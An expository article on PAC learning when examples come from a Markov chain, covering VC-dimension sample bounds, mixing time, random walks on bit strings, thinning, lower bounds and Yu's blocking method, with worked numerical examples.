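# Learning from random-walk examples instead of independent examples in PAC learning theory

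## Independent examples, Markov chains and mixing time

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning is a mathematical theory of learning from labelled examples. Its central question is how many examples an algorithm needs before the rule it outputs will label new cases with few errors. The usual theory assumes that examples are independent, with each one drawn from the same fixed distribution regardless of earlier draws. Data that arrive over time are seldom independent. Tomorrow's weather resembles today's, and a simulation of a physical system moves from one configuration to a slightly different one. The simplest mathematical model of such data is a Markov chain, a random sequence in which the next state depends only on the present one. David Aldous and Umesh Vazirani studied PAC learning with examples from a Markov chain in 1990, and theorists have been working out since then how much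 of the usual theory still holds.

A simple random walk on bit strings starts from a random string of 20 bits and, at each step, flips the bit at a randomly chosen position. A learner receives each string with its label and has to find the rule that determines the label. For example, the label might be 1 when bits 3 and 7 are both 1, and 0 otherwise. Consecutive strings agree in 19 of 20 positions, so each new string is far from an independent sample. But if the label changes from one string to the next, the learner knows that the rule depends on the bit that just flipped. Determining whether this learner needs more examples than one with independent strings, or can do better, requires an exact statement of the guarantee for independent examples and a measure of how fast a Markov chain moves away from its starting point.

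### What PAC learning requires

The theory goes back to Leslie Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), which treated learning as a computation that has to finish in a feasible number of steps. A concept was a yes-or-no function of a set of Boolean variables. The learner could call a routine that returned a random positive example, meaning an input on which the concept is true, and for some classes it could also ask an oracle whether an input of its own choosing was positive. The positive examples followed a fixed distribution D, which could be any distribution. A class of concepts was learnable if a single algorithm worked for every concept in the class and every D. With probability at least 1 − 1/h, the algorithm had to output a rule that never accepted a negative input and missed at most a 1/h share of the positive ones. Its running time had to be polynomial in h, the number of variables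 and the size of the concept. Valiant used h for both accuracy and confidence, and remarked that two separate parameters would be more precise.

Later work adopted the two parameters and let the learner make both false positives and false negatives. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) gives a definition close to the one now in general use. Fix a class C of rules, a target rule c in C and a probability distribution P over inputs. The learner receives m inputs drawn independently from P, each labeled by c, and outputs a rule. The error of that rule is the probability that it disagrees with c on a new draw from P. The learner succeeds with sample size m(ε, δ) if, for every target in C, its error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. In the name "probably approximately correct", "probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to ε.

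Blumer and colleagues also required one sample size m(ε, δ) to work for every distribution P, which is what "distribution-free" means. In their example, the concept "man of medium build" is a rectangle in the plane of heights and weights. The learner outputs the smallest rectangle that contains all the positive examples, and (4/ε) ln(4/δ) examples suffice, or 480 for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. The bound holds even though tall men tend to be heavier, because P may be any distribution on pairs of height and weight. PAC learning therefore allows correlation within an example but not between one example and the next.

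Everything above assumes the realizable case, in which some rule in the class fits the labels perfectly. In the agnostic case, the labels may be arbitrary and no rule in the class has to fit them. *MCMC Learning* (Kanade and Mossel, 2015) defines opt as the smallest error that any rule in the class achieves, and requires the learner to output a rule with error at most opt + ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

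### How many independent examples

The number of examples needed depends on how rich the class is. The right measure of richness is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, usually written d, which is the size of the largest set of points that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. Intervals on the real line have VC dimension 2. For any two points, there are intervals that contain both, neither, or just one of them. For three points, no interval contains the outer two without the middle one.

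Blumer and colleagues proved that a class is learnable in the distribution-free sense exactly when d is finite, apart from a mild technical condition. They also showed that a learner can output any rule in the class that agrees with the whole sample, and that it succeeds once the number of examples reaches the larger of (4/ε) log₂(2/δ) and (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε). For intervals, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that comes to 2,568 examples.

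In the realizable case the true requirement is of order

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε,

which means that no learner can do better by more than a constant factor and that some learner does as well. One can see why nobody beats it from a distribution that appears in *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016), a paper that treats ordinary learners alongside quantum ones. Take d + 1 points that the class can label in every way. Give one of them probability 1 − 4ε and let the other d share the remaining 4ε equally. The label of each rare point is then a separate coin toss as far as the learner is concerned, and on a rare point it has not received it can only guess. If more than half the rare points are missing from the sample, wrong guesses on half of those push the expected error above ε. The learner therefore needs about d/2 draws that land on rare points, and since only a 4ε share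 of draws do, it needs roughly d/(8ε) examples in all. The log(1/δ) term comes from a simpler obstacle. Two rules may differ only on a region of probability ε, and a sample of m examples misses that region altogether with probability (1 − ε)^m.

The 1989 upper bound multiplies d by an extra log(1/ε), which many people tried to remove. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, removed it and so matched the lower bound, using a learner that may output a rule from outside the class.

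In the agnostic case the requirement rises to order (d + log(1/δ)) / ε². The ε is squared because the learner has to compare imperfect rules. When two rules' errors differ by ε, finding the better one means estimating frequencies to within about ε, which takes on the order of 1/ε² observations, as does telling a slightly biased coin from a fair one. With d = 2, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, and ignoring constants, the realizable formula gives 132 examples and the agnostic one 2,642. In the agnostic case, choosing the rule with the fewest mistakes on the sample is already optimal up to a constant. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) attributes this result to Michel Talagrand's 1994 work.

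### Where independence enters

A short proof for finite classes, which Blumer and colleagues include, shows where independence is used. Suppose the class has N rules and the realizable case holds. A bad rule, meaning one with error more than ε, agrees with the target on a single example with probability less than 1 − ε. Because the examples are independent, these probabilities multiply, so a bad rule agrees with all m examples with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most N bad rules, so the probability that any of them fits the sample is less than N e^(−εm), which is at most δ once m is at least (1/ε) ln(N/δ). With 1,000 rules, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, 231 examples are enough.

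The proof uses independence only to multiply the probabilities that each example misses the region where a bad rule is wrong. Without independence, the probability that a bad rule fits the whole sample is still a product, but each factor is now the conditional probability that the next example misses the region, given that all the earlier ones missed it. If the sequence keeps repeating its first example, every factor after the first equals 1, so a bad rule with error just over ε fits the sample with probability close to 1 − ε, however long the sample is.

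The proof does not need full independence, however. Valiant's counting argument, which he illustrated with marbles drawn from an urn, requires only that each new draw have at least a 1/h chance of success whatever the earlier draws were. A slowly changing sequence does not meet this condition from one example to the next, but it may meet a similar one over a longer stretch if, after enough steps, its state depends very little on where it was before. The theory of mixing addresses how many steps are enough.

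### Mixing time and spectral gap

A Markov chain on a finite set of states has a transition matrix P, whose entry P(x, y) is the probability of moving from x to y in one step. For example, the states could be dry and wet days, where a wet day follows a dry one with probability 0.1 and a dry day follows a wet one with probability 0.3. A stationary distribution π is one that a step of the chain leaves unchanged, so πP = π. Here π gives dry days probability 0.75 and wet days 0.25, since the probability of a dry day after one step is then 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. When a learner's examples come from a chain, π replaces the fixed distribution of the usual theory. Kanade and Mossel, for instance, define the error of a rule as the probability that it mislabels a state drawn from π.

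The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It measures how close a chain's distribution is to π. Starting from a wet day, the next day is dry with probability 0.3, compared with 0.75 under π, so the distance from π after one step is 0.45.

The University of Cambridge's *Mixing times of Markov Chains*, lecture notes from 2024 and 2025, gives the standard definition of mixing time. Let d(t) be the chain's distance from π after t steps from the worst starting state for that t (this d is unrelated to the VC dimension). The mixing time t_mix is the first t at which d(t) is at most 1/4. In the weather example, the worst start is a wet day, and the distance shrinks by a factor of 0.6 each day, to 0.45, 0.27 and then 0.162, so the mixing time is 3 days. The threshold of 1/4 is a convention, and its exact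 value matters little because after ℓ mixing times the distance is at most 2^(−ℓ). Seven mixing times bring it below 0.01.

The factor 0.6 is an eigenvalue of the transition matrix. Every transition matrix has 1 as its largest eigenvalue, and the spectral gap is one minus the second largest, here 0.4. Its inverse, 2.5 in this example, is the relaxation time t_rel. (Some chains have large negative eigenvalues, and for those one uses the largest absolute value below 1; a chain that stays put with probability at least 1/2 at every step has no negative eigenvalues.) The mixing time and the relaxation time measure slightly different things. For reversible chains, those whose statistics are the same forwards and backwards in time, Hsu, Kontorovich and colleagues (2017), in *Mixing Time Estimation in Reversible Markov Chains from a Single Sample Path*, quote the standard relation between them:

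(t_rel − 1) ln 2 ≤ t_mix ≤ t_rel ln(4/π_min),

where π_min is the stationary probability of the rarest state. When some states are very rare the two sides lie far apart, and it then matters a good deal which of the two quantities a learning bound contains.

Independent sampling is itself a Markov chain, one whose transition probabilities are the same from every state. A single step from any state gives exactly π, so its mixing time and spectral gap are both 1. At the other extreme, some chains never mix, such as the bit-flipping walk from the opening. Each flip changes the number of ones by one, so a walk that starts at the all-zero string has an even number of ones after an even number of steps and an odd number after an odd number of steps. At any given step it can therefore be at no more than half of all strings, and its distance to the uniform distribution never drops below 1/2. Such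 a chain is called periodic, and its mixing time is infinite.

### The resampling chain

Two chains will serve as running examples. The first is the resampling chain, the simplest one with an adjustable amount of correlation. It is defined by a distribution π and a number τ ≥ 1. At each step, the chain keeps its present state with probability 1 − 1/τ and otherwise draws a new state from π, independently of the old one. With τ = 1, this is independent sampling. With τ = 100, the chain stays at one example for about 100 steps on average, so a run of 10,000 steps contains only about 100 fresh draws.

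Its mixing time follows from one observation. After t steps either the chain has made at least one fresh draw, in which case its state has distribution π exactly, or it is still at its starting state x. The second possibility has probability (1 − 1/τ)^t. The total variation distance from π is therefore

(1 − 1/τ)^t × (1 − π(x)).

The factor 1 − π(x) appears because π itself puts some weight on x. It is close to 1 when no single state has much probability. In that case, setting the distance equal to 1/4 gives (1 − 1/τ)^t ≈ 1/4. Because (1 − 1/τ)^t is close to e^(−t/τ) for large τ, the mixing time is about τ ln 4, or 1.39τ. For τ = 100 the exact figure is 138 steps. Every eigenvalue other than 1 equals 1 − 1/τ, so the spectral gap is 1/τ and the relaxation time is exactly τ.

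The two-day weather chain is a resampling chain with τ = 2.5 and π = (0.75, 0.25). On a wet day it draws a new state from π with probability 0.4, and that state is dry with probability 0.75, so a dry day follows a wet one with probability 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3, as in the original description. Every chain that mixes has a similar, though usually less simple, structure. The Cambridge notes use this structure to prove that a finite chain converges to π. They look at the chain only every r steps, for a suitable r, and treat each r-step jump as a fresh draw from π with some fixed probability α and as a move under some other transition rule otherwise. The proof needs only that the chain can reach every state from every other and that it is not periodic. This α may be tiny, so the proof shows that a chain mixes but doesn't give a useful estimate of how fast.

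### The updating walk

The other running example is a modified bit-flipping walk, which Elbaz, Lee and colleagues call the updating random walk in *Separating Models of Learning from Correlated and Uncorrelated Data*. Each step picks one of the n positions at random and replaces its bit with a fresh random bit. Half the time the new bit equals the old one and the string doesn't change, so the walk no longer always alternates between strings with even and odd numbers of ones. The two walks are interchangeable for a learner. Deleting consecutive repeats from an updating walk leaves a flipping walk, and a learner with a flipping walk can simulate an updating walk by tossing a fair coin at each step, repeating the current string on heads and moving to the next one on tails.

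How long does it take before the walk's string has nothing to do with the one it started from? Elbaz and colleagues answer with the argument for the coupon collector, who buys random coupons until he has one of each kind. Once the walk has refreshed every position at least once, all n bits are new coin tosses and the string is uniform and independent of the old one. A given position escapes a single step with probability 1 − 1/n, and escapes k steps with probability (1 − 1/n)^k, at most e^(−k/n). The probability that any of the n positions escapes is at most n e^(−k/n). Set this equal to δ and solve for k:

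k = n ln(n/δ).

After that many steps the walk has refreshed every bit with probability at least 1 − δ. For n = 20 and δ = 0.01 this is about 152 steps. Taking δ = 1/4 gives an upper bound on the mixing time, 88 steps for n = 20.

The real mixing time is about half of that, because the string can be close to uniform before every bit has been updated. After t steps, roughly n e^(−t/n) positions are still untouched, which is √n positions at t = ½ n ln n. If the walk started from all zeros, those √n remaining zeros shift the count of ones by no more than its ordinary random fluctuation, and a few more multiples of n steps make the shift undetectable. The Cambridge notes prove that ½ n ln n is the right leading term. Their upper bound, 4d(t)² ≤ (1 + e^(−2t/n))^n − 1, puts the mixing time for n = 20 at no more than 45 steps.

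The spectral gap of the updating walk can also be derived directly. With bits written as +1 and −1, a parity is the product of the bits in some set S, and its sign shows whether the number of −1s in S is even or odd. One step refreshes a bit of S with probability |S|/n, and the product is then +1 or −1 with equal probability, so it averages to zero. Otherwise the product stays the same. A step therefore multiplies the parity's expected value by 1 − |S|/n, and Kanade and Mossel point out that this makes every parity an eigenvector of the walk with that eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue below 1 belongs to the single bits, so the gap is 1/n and the relaxation time is n. The general inequality between relaxation time and mixing time is loose here, and for n = 20 it would allow a mixing time of up to 305 steps.

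Two chains with the same number of states can have very different mixing times. The updating walk on the 1,024 ten-bit strings mixes within 19 steps, by the same bound. Another walk moves on 1,024 states arranged in a circle, staying put with probability 1/2 and otherwise moving to one of the two neighbours. The Cambridge notes show that a walk of this kind on n states needs at least n²/33 steps to mix, which is more than 31,000 here.

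### Two questions about correlated examples

A learner on a Markov chain could use the theory for independent examples if it waited long enough between the examples it kept. Hsu and colleagues put the wait for a nearly independent draw at the order of t_mix steps. On the 20-bit updating walk, a learner that kept one string in every 152 would have a nearly independent sample, and the bounds for independent examples would apply almost unchanged. However, it would discard 151 labelled examples for each one it used. Discarding examples in this way does not settle how large a sample a learner needs when examples are correlated, or whether the factor of the mixing time is necessary or only a by-product of this crude method.

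The other question is whether correlation can help, mostly by reducing running time. Valiant required feasible computation as well as a small sample, and a class may be learnable from few examples yet have no known fast learning algorithm. Elbaz and colleagues note that among polynomially many independent random n-bit strings, with high probability every pair differs in nearly half the positions or more. A random walk supplies a pair that differs in one bit at every step, and for some Boolean functions such pairs make a fast algorithm possible.

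## The first Markovian model and the cost of correlation, 1990 to 1995

In Valiant's model, the learner receives random examples drawn independently of one another. Aldous and Vazirani (1990), in *A Markovian extension of Valiant's learning model*, instead put the learner on a graph, possibly exponentially large, with one example at each vertex. The learner moves by a random walk, uses its current hypothesis to classify the example at each vertex it reaches, and revises the hypothesis after a mistake. Aldous and Vazirani judged a learning algorithm by its expected number of mistakes as a function of the number of steps. They presented the model at a conference in October 1990 and published the journal version in 1995. According to Bshouty, Mossel and colleagues, in *Learning DNF from Random Walks*, Aldous and Vazirani were the first to study variants of PAC learning in which the examples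 come from a random process instead of independent draws.

The bit-flipping walk is one instance of the model. Its graph has the n-bit strings as vertices and an edge between any two strings that differ in one bit, so for 20 bits there are 1,048,576 vertices with 20 edges each. On other graphs, the number of edges can vary from vertex to vertex. If every step follows a randomly chosen edge of an undirected graph, the stationary probability of a vertex is proportional to its number of edges. To see why, give each vertex a weight equal to its number of edges. In one step, a weight of 1 moves along each edge in each direction, so every vertex loses as much as it gains and the weights do not change. The graph therefore determines both how often each example appears and how strongly successive examples depend on each other, whereas in Valiant's model only the frequencies could vary.

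### Occam algorithms on a walk

Aldous and Vazirani studied how well Occam algorithms predict in this setting. Blumer and colleagues introduced these algorithms in 1987 and named them after Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. An Occam algorithm receives m labelled examples and, in polynomial time, outputs a rule that agrees with all of them. The rule's description is at most p·m^α bits long, where α is a constant below 1 and p is a polynomial in the number of variables and the size of the target rule. Writing down the m labels would take m bits, so for large m the rule has to compress them.

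With independent examples, the proof for finite classes shows that such a rule predicts well. There are 2^b strings of b bits, so the rules with b-bit descriptions form a class of at most 2^b rules. Putting N = 2^b into the bound m ≥ (1/ε) ln(N/δ) gives

m ≥ (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

A 100-bit rule that fits 1,479 independent examples therefore has error at most 0.05 with probability 0.99. The description length b can also grow with the sample size m. If b = 10√m, the right-hand side grows only like √m, and m exceeds it after about 19,400 examples.

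That proof does not carry over to a random walk. But a rule that agrees with every example so far can be wrong only on vertices that the walk has not yet visited. Kanade and Mossel describe the number of new vertices visited as the main interest of Aldous and Vazirani's work.

Learning an interval shows how much a random walk can change the number of mistakes. The possible examples are numbered from 1 to 1,024, and the positive ones form an interval. The learner guesses "positive" only inside the smallest interval that contains all the positive examples so far. This rule is described by its two endpoints, which take 20 bits however long the sample is. With independent examples, the learner errs only when the newest example is positive and lies further left or right than every earlier positive. Any of the first n + 1 examples is equally likely to be the newest, and at most two of them lie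 beyond all the other positives on one side, so the probability of a mistake after n examples is at most 2/(n + 1). Over 1,000 examples, the expected number of mistakes is therefore at most about 15.

Suppose the examples now come from the slow walk on a circle of 1,024 states, starting deep inside a long positive stretch. In 1,000 steps the walk visits about 36 different numbers on average. Each new number lies just outside the learner's current interval, so the learner mislabels it. The symmetry argument fails because the newest position of a walk is much more likely to be an extreme than a typical earlier position is. On this stretch, a learner that repeated the last label it saw would make no mistakes after the first, but it would know nothing about where the interval ends.

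### Mistakes on the path and error under the stationary distribution

For independent examples, the probability of a mistake on the next example equals the error of the current rule, because the next example comes from the same distribution that defines the error. On a Markov chain, the next example depends on the present one, so the two measures can differ greatly. Later work on random walks over bit strings, including that of Elbaz and colleagues, kept the PAC goal of finding a rule with low error under the stationary distribution. Elbaz and colleagues also point out that Aldous and Vazirani did not consider the running time of learning algorithms.

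On the resampling chain with τ = 50, a learner that always repeats the last label can err only when the chain makes a fresh draw, which happens on 2% of steps. If a share p of the stationary distribution π is positive, the fresh label differs from the old one with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1/2, so in the long run the learner errs on at most 1% of steps. But its prediction depends only on the last label, so when p = 1/2 it mislabels a new draw from π half the time.

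The bit-flipping walk behaves similarly. Suppose the examples are 20-bit strings, labeled 1 when bits 3 and 7 are both 1. The label changes only when the walk flips one of those two bits while the other is 1, which has probability 2/20 × 1/2, or 5%. Repeating the last label is therefore right on 95% of steps. On random strings, however, always predicting 0 has error 25%, and always predicting 1 has error 75%.

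Correlation can even lower the number of mistakes while raising the error of the final rule. When the interval learner runs for 50,000 steps on the resampling chain with τ = 50, it sees only about 1,000 fresh draws. Repeated examples cause no mistakes, so the expected number of mistakes is at most about 15, compared with a bound of about 23 for 50,000 independent examples. But the bound on the final rule's stationary error is 2/1,001, or 0.2%, for the chain and 0.004% for the independent examples. With fewer new examples, the learner on the chain has fewer chances to make mistakes but also learns less.

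A rule with low stationary error makes few mistakes on a long path, but the mistakes come in clumps. If the rule is wrong on 1% of the stationary distribution, then about once every 5,000 steps the resampling chain enters the region where the rule is wrong and stays there for about 50 steps, so the rule makes about 50 mistakes in a row.

For a finite class, a learner can limit its mistakes without assuming anything about the sequence of examples. The halving algorithm predicts by majority vote among the rules that have fitted every label so far. Each mistake eliminates at least half of those rules, so with N rules the algorithm makes at most log₂ N mistakes, or 9 for a class of 1,000. This bound holds on a random walk, on a sequence that never changes, and on one that an adversary chooses. The algorithm usually takes too long to run because it has to consult every rule. No comparable guarantee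 exists for stationary error, where the sample size has to depend on the chain.

### Thinning

Thinning means keeping every k-th example and running an ordinary PAC algorithm on those. It gives low stationary error on any chain with a known mixing time. Kanade and Mossel credit David Gamarnik (1999) with observing that a chain can simulate independent samples once its mixing time has passed. Bresler, Nagaraj and colleagues (2020) give a full proof in *Least Squares Regression with Markovian Data*, and the proof below is a close variant of it.

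Suppose an ordinary learner succeeds with probability 1 − δ when it has n independent examples from π. For a small number η, let the gap k be large enough that after k steps from any starting state, the chain's distribution is within total variation distance η of π. Each kept example is then nearly a draw from π, whatever the previous kept example was.

The next step uses a coupling to turn "nearly" into a probability. If two distributions have total variation distance η, their histograms overlap in a share 1 − η of their area. With probability 1 − η, the coupling draws one value from the overlap and gives it to both variables. Otherwise, it draws each variable's value separately, from the part of that variable's histogram outside the overlap. Each variable then has its own distribution, and the two differ with probability exactly η.

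This applies to the kept examples one at a time. The first, X₁, has a distribution within η of π, so it has a partner Z₁ that is drawn exactly from π and equals X₁ except with probability at most η. Given everything before it, X₂ also has a distribution within η of π, so it too has a partner Z₂ drawn exactly from π. Because Z₂ has distribution π whatever came before, it is independent of Z₁. Repeating this gives n partners Z₁, …, Zₙ that are independent draws from π.

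It remains to add up the failures. Each pair differs with probability at most η, so the probability that any of the n pairs differs is at most nη. If none differs, the learner has received exactly an independent sample, labels included, since the state determines the label. The learner on the thinned path therefore fails with probability at most

δ + nη.

For example, with a class of 550 rules, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.025, the bound for finite classes requires 1,000 independent examples. If the examples come from the resampling chain with τ = 50, and the coupling is also allowed a total failure probability of 0.025, then η = 0.025/1,000 = 0.000025. On this chain the distance from π after k steps is at most (1 − 1/50)^k, which first falls below η at k = 525. The learner therefore needs 1,000 × 525 = 525,000 steps, keeps only every 525th example, and succeeds with probability at least 0.95.

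For a general chain with a known mixing time, the gap can be calculated from the bound that the distance is at most 2^(−ℓ) after ℓ mixing times, so 16 mixing times are enough to bring it below 0.000025. The resampling chain with τ = 50 has a mixing time of 69 steps, which gives a gap of 1,104 steps, about twice the gap from the direct calculation. The gap is larger because the bound only guarantees that the distance halves in each mixing time, while on this chain it falls by a factor of four.

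The same argument covers walks on bit strings. On the 20-bit updating walk, the coupon collector's bound with η = 0.000025 gives a gap of 272 steps, so 1,000 nearly independent strings take 272,000 steps. Bshouty and colleagues use this argument to show that learning from a random walk is at most polynomially harder than learning from independent uniform examples, with the small chance of failure counted as part of the confidence parameter δ. A learner on the flipping walk can first convert it to an updating walk and then keep only strings that are far enough apart.

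The gap grows slowly with the number of examples. For the same total failure probability, the resampling chain with τ = 50 needs a gap of 525 to keep 1,000 examples and 867 to keep a million. The gap on this chain is about τ ln(n/0.025) for n kept examples, and the logarithm arises only because all n couplings must succeed at once.

### Why the factor of τ is unavoidable

On the resampling chain, no method can avoid the factor τ itself. A path of m steps contains the starting draw and about m/τ later ones, and the remaining examples are repeats. The times of the fresh draws do not depend on the target rule, so a learner with independent examples could simulate such a path by moving to its next example with probability 1/τ at each step and otherwise repeating the current one. Suppose that τ = 50 and a problem requires 1,000 independent examples. An algorithm that succeeded on paths of 20,000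 steps would also succeed on simulated paths, which use only about 400 independent examples, fewer than the problem requires. Any learner on the chain therefore needs about 50,000 steps. The number of fresh draws in 50,000 steps has a standard deviation of about 31, so the correction for chance is small.

The lower bound for independent examples carries over in both of its parts. Its hard distribution puts probability 4ε on d rare points together, and a learner has to see about half of them. Fresh draws land on rare points at a rate of 4ε/τ per step, so the learner needs roughly τd/(8ε) steps. For d = 10, ε = 0.05 and τ = 50 that is 1,250 steps, against 25 independent examples. The part with log(1/δ) comes from two rules that differ only on a region of probability ε. The chain starts outside the region with probability 1 − ε and, while outside, enters it with probability ε/τ at each step.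 The probability that m steps miss the region is therefore

(1 − ε)(1 − ε/τ)^(m−1).

With ε = 0.05, 90 independent examples reach the region with probability 0.99. The chain with τ = 50 needs 4,553 steps, about 51 times as many.

Bresler and colleagues use the same missed region to prove a lower bound for regression, where the learner predicts a number instead of a yes-or-no label. Their chain has two states, one of them rare, and a path that starts in the common state may take a long time to reach the rare one. Until it does, the learner has no information about the part of the answer that depends on the rare state. Their chain is a resampling chain, like the weather chain.

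The missed-region formula also gives an upper bound, and with it a measure of what thinning wastes. A bad rule fits the whole path only if the path misses the region where the rule is wrong. For a rule with error above ε, that probability is at most (1 − ε/τ)^m, which is at most e^(−εm/τ). Adding up over N rules, the proof for finite classes goes through unchanged and gives

m ≥ (τ/ε) ln(N/δ).

This is the bound for independent examples multiplied by τ. For the class of 550 rules it gives 50,000 steps, less than a tenth of the 525,000 that thinning used. Thinning needs more steps by a logarithmic factor, here about 10.6. A learner that uses all its examples avoids this factor on this chain. For other chains, methods such as blocking let the analysis use all the examples. Blocking cuts the sequence into long blocks and treats alternate blocks as independent.

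The same penalty applies when labels are noisy. For a fixed class and independent examples, the agnostic requirement of order 1/ε² means that after n examples the excess error, the amount by which the learner's error exceeds that of the best rule, is of order 1/√n. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Minimax Optimality and Spectral Routing for Majority-Vote Ensembles under Markov Dependence*, consider stationary reversible chains of a fixed dimension with mixing time at most T_mix. They prove that once n exceeds a constant multiple of T_mix, no learner can guarantee an expected excess error below order √(T_mix/n) on all of these chains. This is the independent rate with n/T_mix in place of n, so a chain that mixes nine times more slowly may require nine times as many examples. In their setting the label is part of the chain's state, so a chain that stays where it is repeats the label along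 with the input. If each visit to a state instead produced a label with fresh noise, a learner could average out the noise over repeated visits, and some regression methods use this to avoid part of the factor of T_mix.

These lower bounds concern the worst chain with a given mixing time, and another chain with the same mixing time may require far fewer examples. Suppose a chain has one slow state with stationary probability 0.001, which it leaves with probability only 0.001 per step. From any other state, the chain enters the slow state with probability about one in a million per step and otherwise moves by independent draws from the other states. The mixing time is nearly 1,400 steps because it is defined by the worst starting state. Yet a stationary path of 1,000 steps avoids the slow state with probability 0.998, and it is then a sequence of independent draws from the other states. A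 learner that multiplied its sample size by the mixing time would collect over a thousand times more data than it needed.

*Optimistic Estimation of Convergence in Markov Chains with the Average-Mixing Time* (2024) criticizes the usual practice of multiplying the sample size for independent data by the worst-case mixing time. Waiting one mixing time lets the chain reach its steady state. Waiting another after each kept example guards against the chain having just landed in its worst possible state, which almost never happens on many paths. *On the Impossibility of Estimating the Average Mixing Time* (2026) interprets the mixing-time factor, for averages over the path, as a conservative cut in the effective sample size, the number of independent examples that would give the same guarantee. On the resampling chain that number is about m/τ, and the interpretation is fair there.

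### No sample size works for every chain

The factor τ can be arbitrarily large, so no finite sample size suffices for all chains. To prove this, take any class containing two rules that agree on some input x and disagree on another input y, and let π give each input probability 1/2. Suppose m examples were enough for every chain, and consider the resampling chain with τ = 100m. With probability 1/2 the path starts at x, and with probability at least 0.99 the chain then makes no fresh draw in m steps. The learner ends up with m copies of one labelled example, and both rules fit it. Whatever label the learner gives to y is wrong for one of the two rules, and a mistake on y means an error of 1/2. If a fair coin toss decides which rule is the target, the learner fails with probability at least 1/2 × 0.99 × 1/2, or nearly 0.25, so it must fail at least that often for one of the rules. Since m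 was arbitrary, no sample size guarantees an error below 1/2 with confidence 0.8 on every chain.

Each of these chains is easy to learn from, given enough steps for its τ. But no single PAC sample size m(ε, δ) works for all of them, as one does for all distributions when the examples are independent. The sample size must also depend on some measure of how slow the chain is. The learner cannot tell from the data alone that it has too few examples, because a path of identical examples looks the same whether π puts nearly all its weight on one state or τ is very large.

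By Aldous and Vazirani's measure, however, the stuck chain is easy to learn. A learner that repeats the last label makes at most one mistake at the start and, with probability at least 0.99, no others in m steps. The chain's slowness makes its path easier to predict, even though it makes the stationary distribution harder to learn.

Learning in the limit is still possible for every chain. Adams and Nobel (2010), in *Uniform convergence of Vapnik-Chervonenkis classes under ergodic sampling*, consider stationary ergodic sequences, in which, roughly, the present and the future become independent on average over longer and longer gaps. This condition is weaker than mixing, and the flipping walk satisfies it when it starts from a uniformly random string, although its mixing time is infinite. Adams and Nobel prove that for any countable class with finite VC dimension, the share of the sample that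 falls in each set converges to that set's probability, uniformly over the class. A learner that outputs any rule consistent with the whole sample therefore has an error that tends to zero on every such sequence. However, the convergence can be arbitrarily slow, and Adams and Nobel note that this rules out distribution-free bounds at a finite sample size like those for independent examples.

Their theorem requires the class to be countable, and their counterexample for uncountable classes shows a failure that would not occur under independent sampling. A point moves around a circle, turning by the same irrational fraction of a full turn at each step. If it starts at a uniformly random position, the sequence is stationary and ergodic. For each point on the circle, the class contains the set of all positions that the rotation reaches from that point, forwards or backwards in time. Any two of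 these sets are either identical or disjoint, so no two points can receive all four labelings and the VC dimension is 1. A path never leaves the set it starts in, so that set contains the whole sample at every sample size, even though it is countable and has probability zero. With m independent uniform draws, almost surely no two sample points share a set, so the largest fraction of the sample in any set is 1/m, which goes to zero as m grows.

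## Sample-size bounds for general Markov chains since 1994

A learner on an ergodic sequence may need arbitrarily many examples to find an accurate rule, so any finite sample-size bound has to depend on how quickly the dependence between examples fades as they get further apart in the sequence. *Rates of Convergence for Empirical Processes of Stationary Mixing Sequences* (Yu, 1994) introduced blocking, a method that many later bounds use. The method covers any stationary sequence, meaning one whose statistics do not change over time, so it applies to a Markov chain that starts from its stationary distribution.

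### Yu's blocking method

The method measures forgetting by the β-mixing coefficient β(a). Compare the distribution of the sequence from a steps ahead onwards, given everything up to now, with its distribution when the past is unknown. The total variation distance between the two, averaged over all pasts, is β(a). For a Markov chain only the present state matters, and the definition becomes

β(a) = Σ π(x) × (distance from π, a steps after starting at x),

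where the sum runs over all states x. On the two-day weather chain this gives 0.375 × 0.6^a. Because β(a) averages over starting states, it is never larger than the worst-case distance that defines the mixing time, and it can be far smaller. On the chain with one slow state of stationary probability 0.001, the worst-case distance after one step is 0.998, while β(1) is about 0.002.

We divide a sample of m = 2μa examples into 2μ consecutive blocks of length a, numbered in order. An even-numbered block then separates each odd-numbered block from the next odd-numbered one, leaving a gap of a steps.

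Conditioning on all the earlier odd blocks changes the distribution of the last odd block by at most β(a) on average. We can therefore replace that block with an independent copy that has the same distribution, including the dependence among the examples inside it, and change the probability of any event by at most β(a). We then do the same to the odd block before it, and continue back to the second one. After μ − 1 replacements, the odd blocks are mutually independent, and the probability of any event has changed by at most (μ − 1)β(a). *Rademacher Complexity Bounds for Non-I.I.D. Processes* (Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2008) states Yu's result in this form.

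The rest of the proof is the usual one, with blocks in place of examples. For a fixed rule, let the score of a block be the fraction of its a examples that the rule mislabels. The scores of the μ copies are independent numbers between 0 and 1, and each has an expected value equal to the rule's error under π. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of such numbers, the probability that the average score falls more than ε below that error is at most e^(−2με²). For a class of N rules, the probability that this happens to any of them is at most Ne^(−2με²).

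The even blocks satisfy the same bound. A rule's observed error on the whole path is the average of its observed errors on the odd and the even blocks, so if it is more than ε too low on the path, it is more than ε too low on at least one of the two sets. The probability that some rule's observed error is misleading by more than ε is therefore at most

2N e^(−2με²) + 2(μ − 1)β(a).

For an infinite class of VC dimension d, the accuracy is of order √((d + log(1/δ))/μ), the same as for μ independent examples. The block length a appears only in the proof, so the learner can fit its rule to the whole path without knowing anything about the mixing. With thinning, the learner must choose a gap before it starts.

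### What blocking gives on the resampling chain

For the resampling chain with τ = 50, β(a) is about 0.98^a if no state has much probability. A path of m = 100,000 steps split into blocks of length 470 has 106 odd blocks, and the replacement term 2(μ − 1)β(a) is 0.016. With δ = 0.05, this leaves 0.034 for the other term. For a class of 550 rules, the bound then guarantees with probability at least 0.95 that every rule's observed error is at most 0.22 below its true error.

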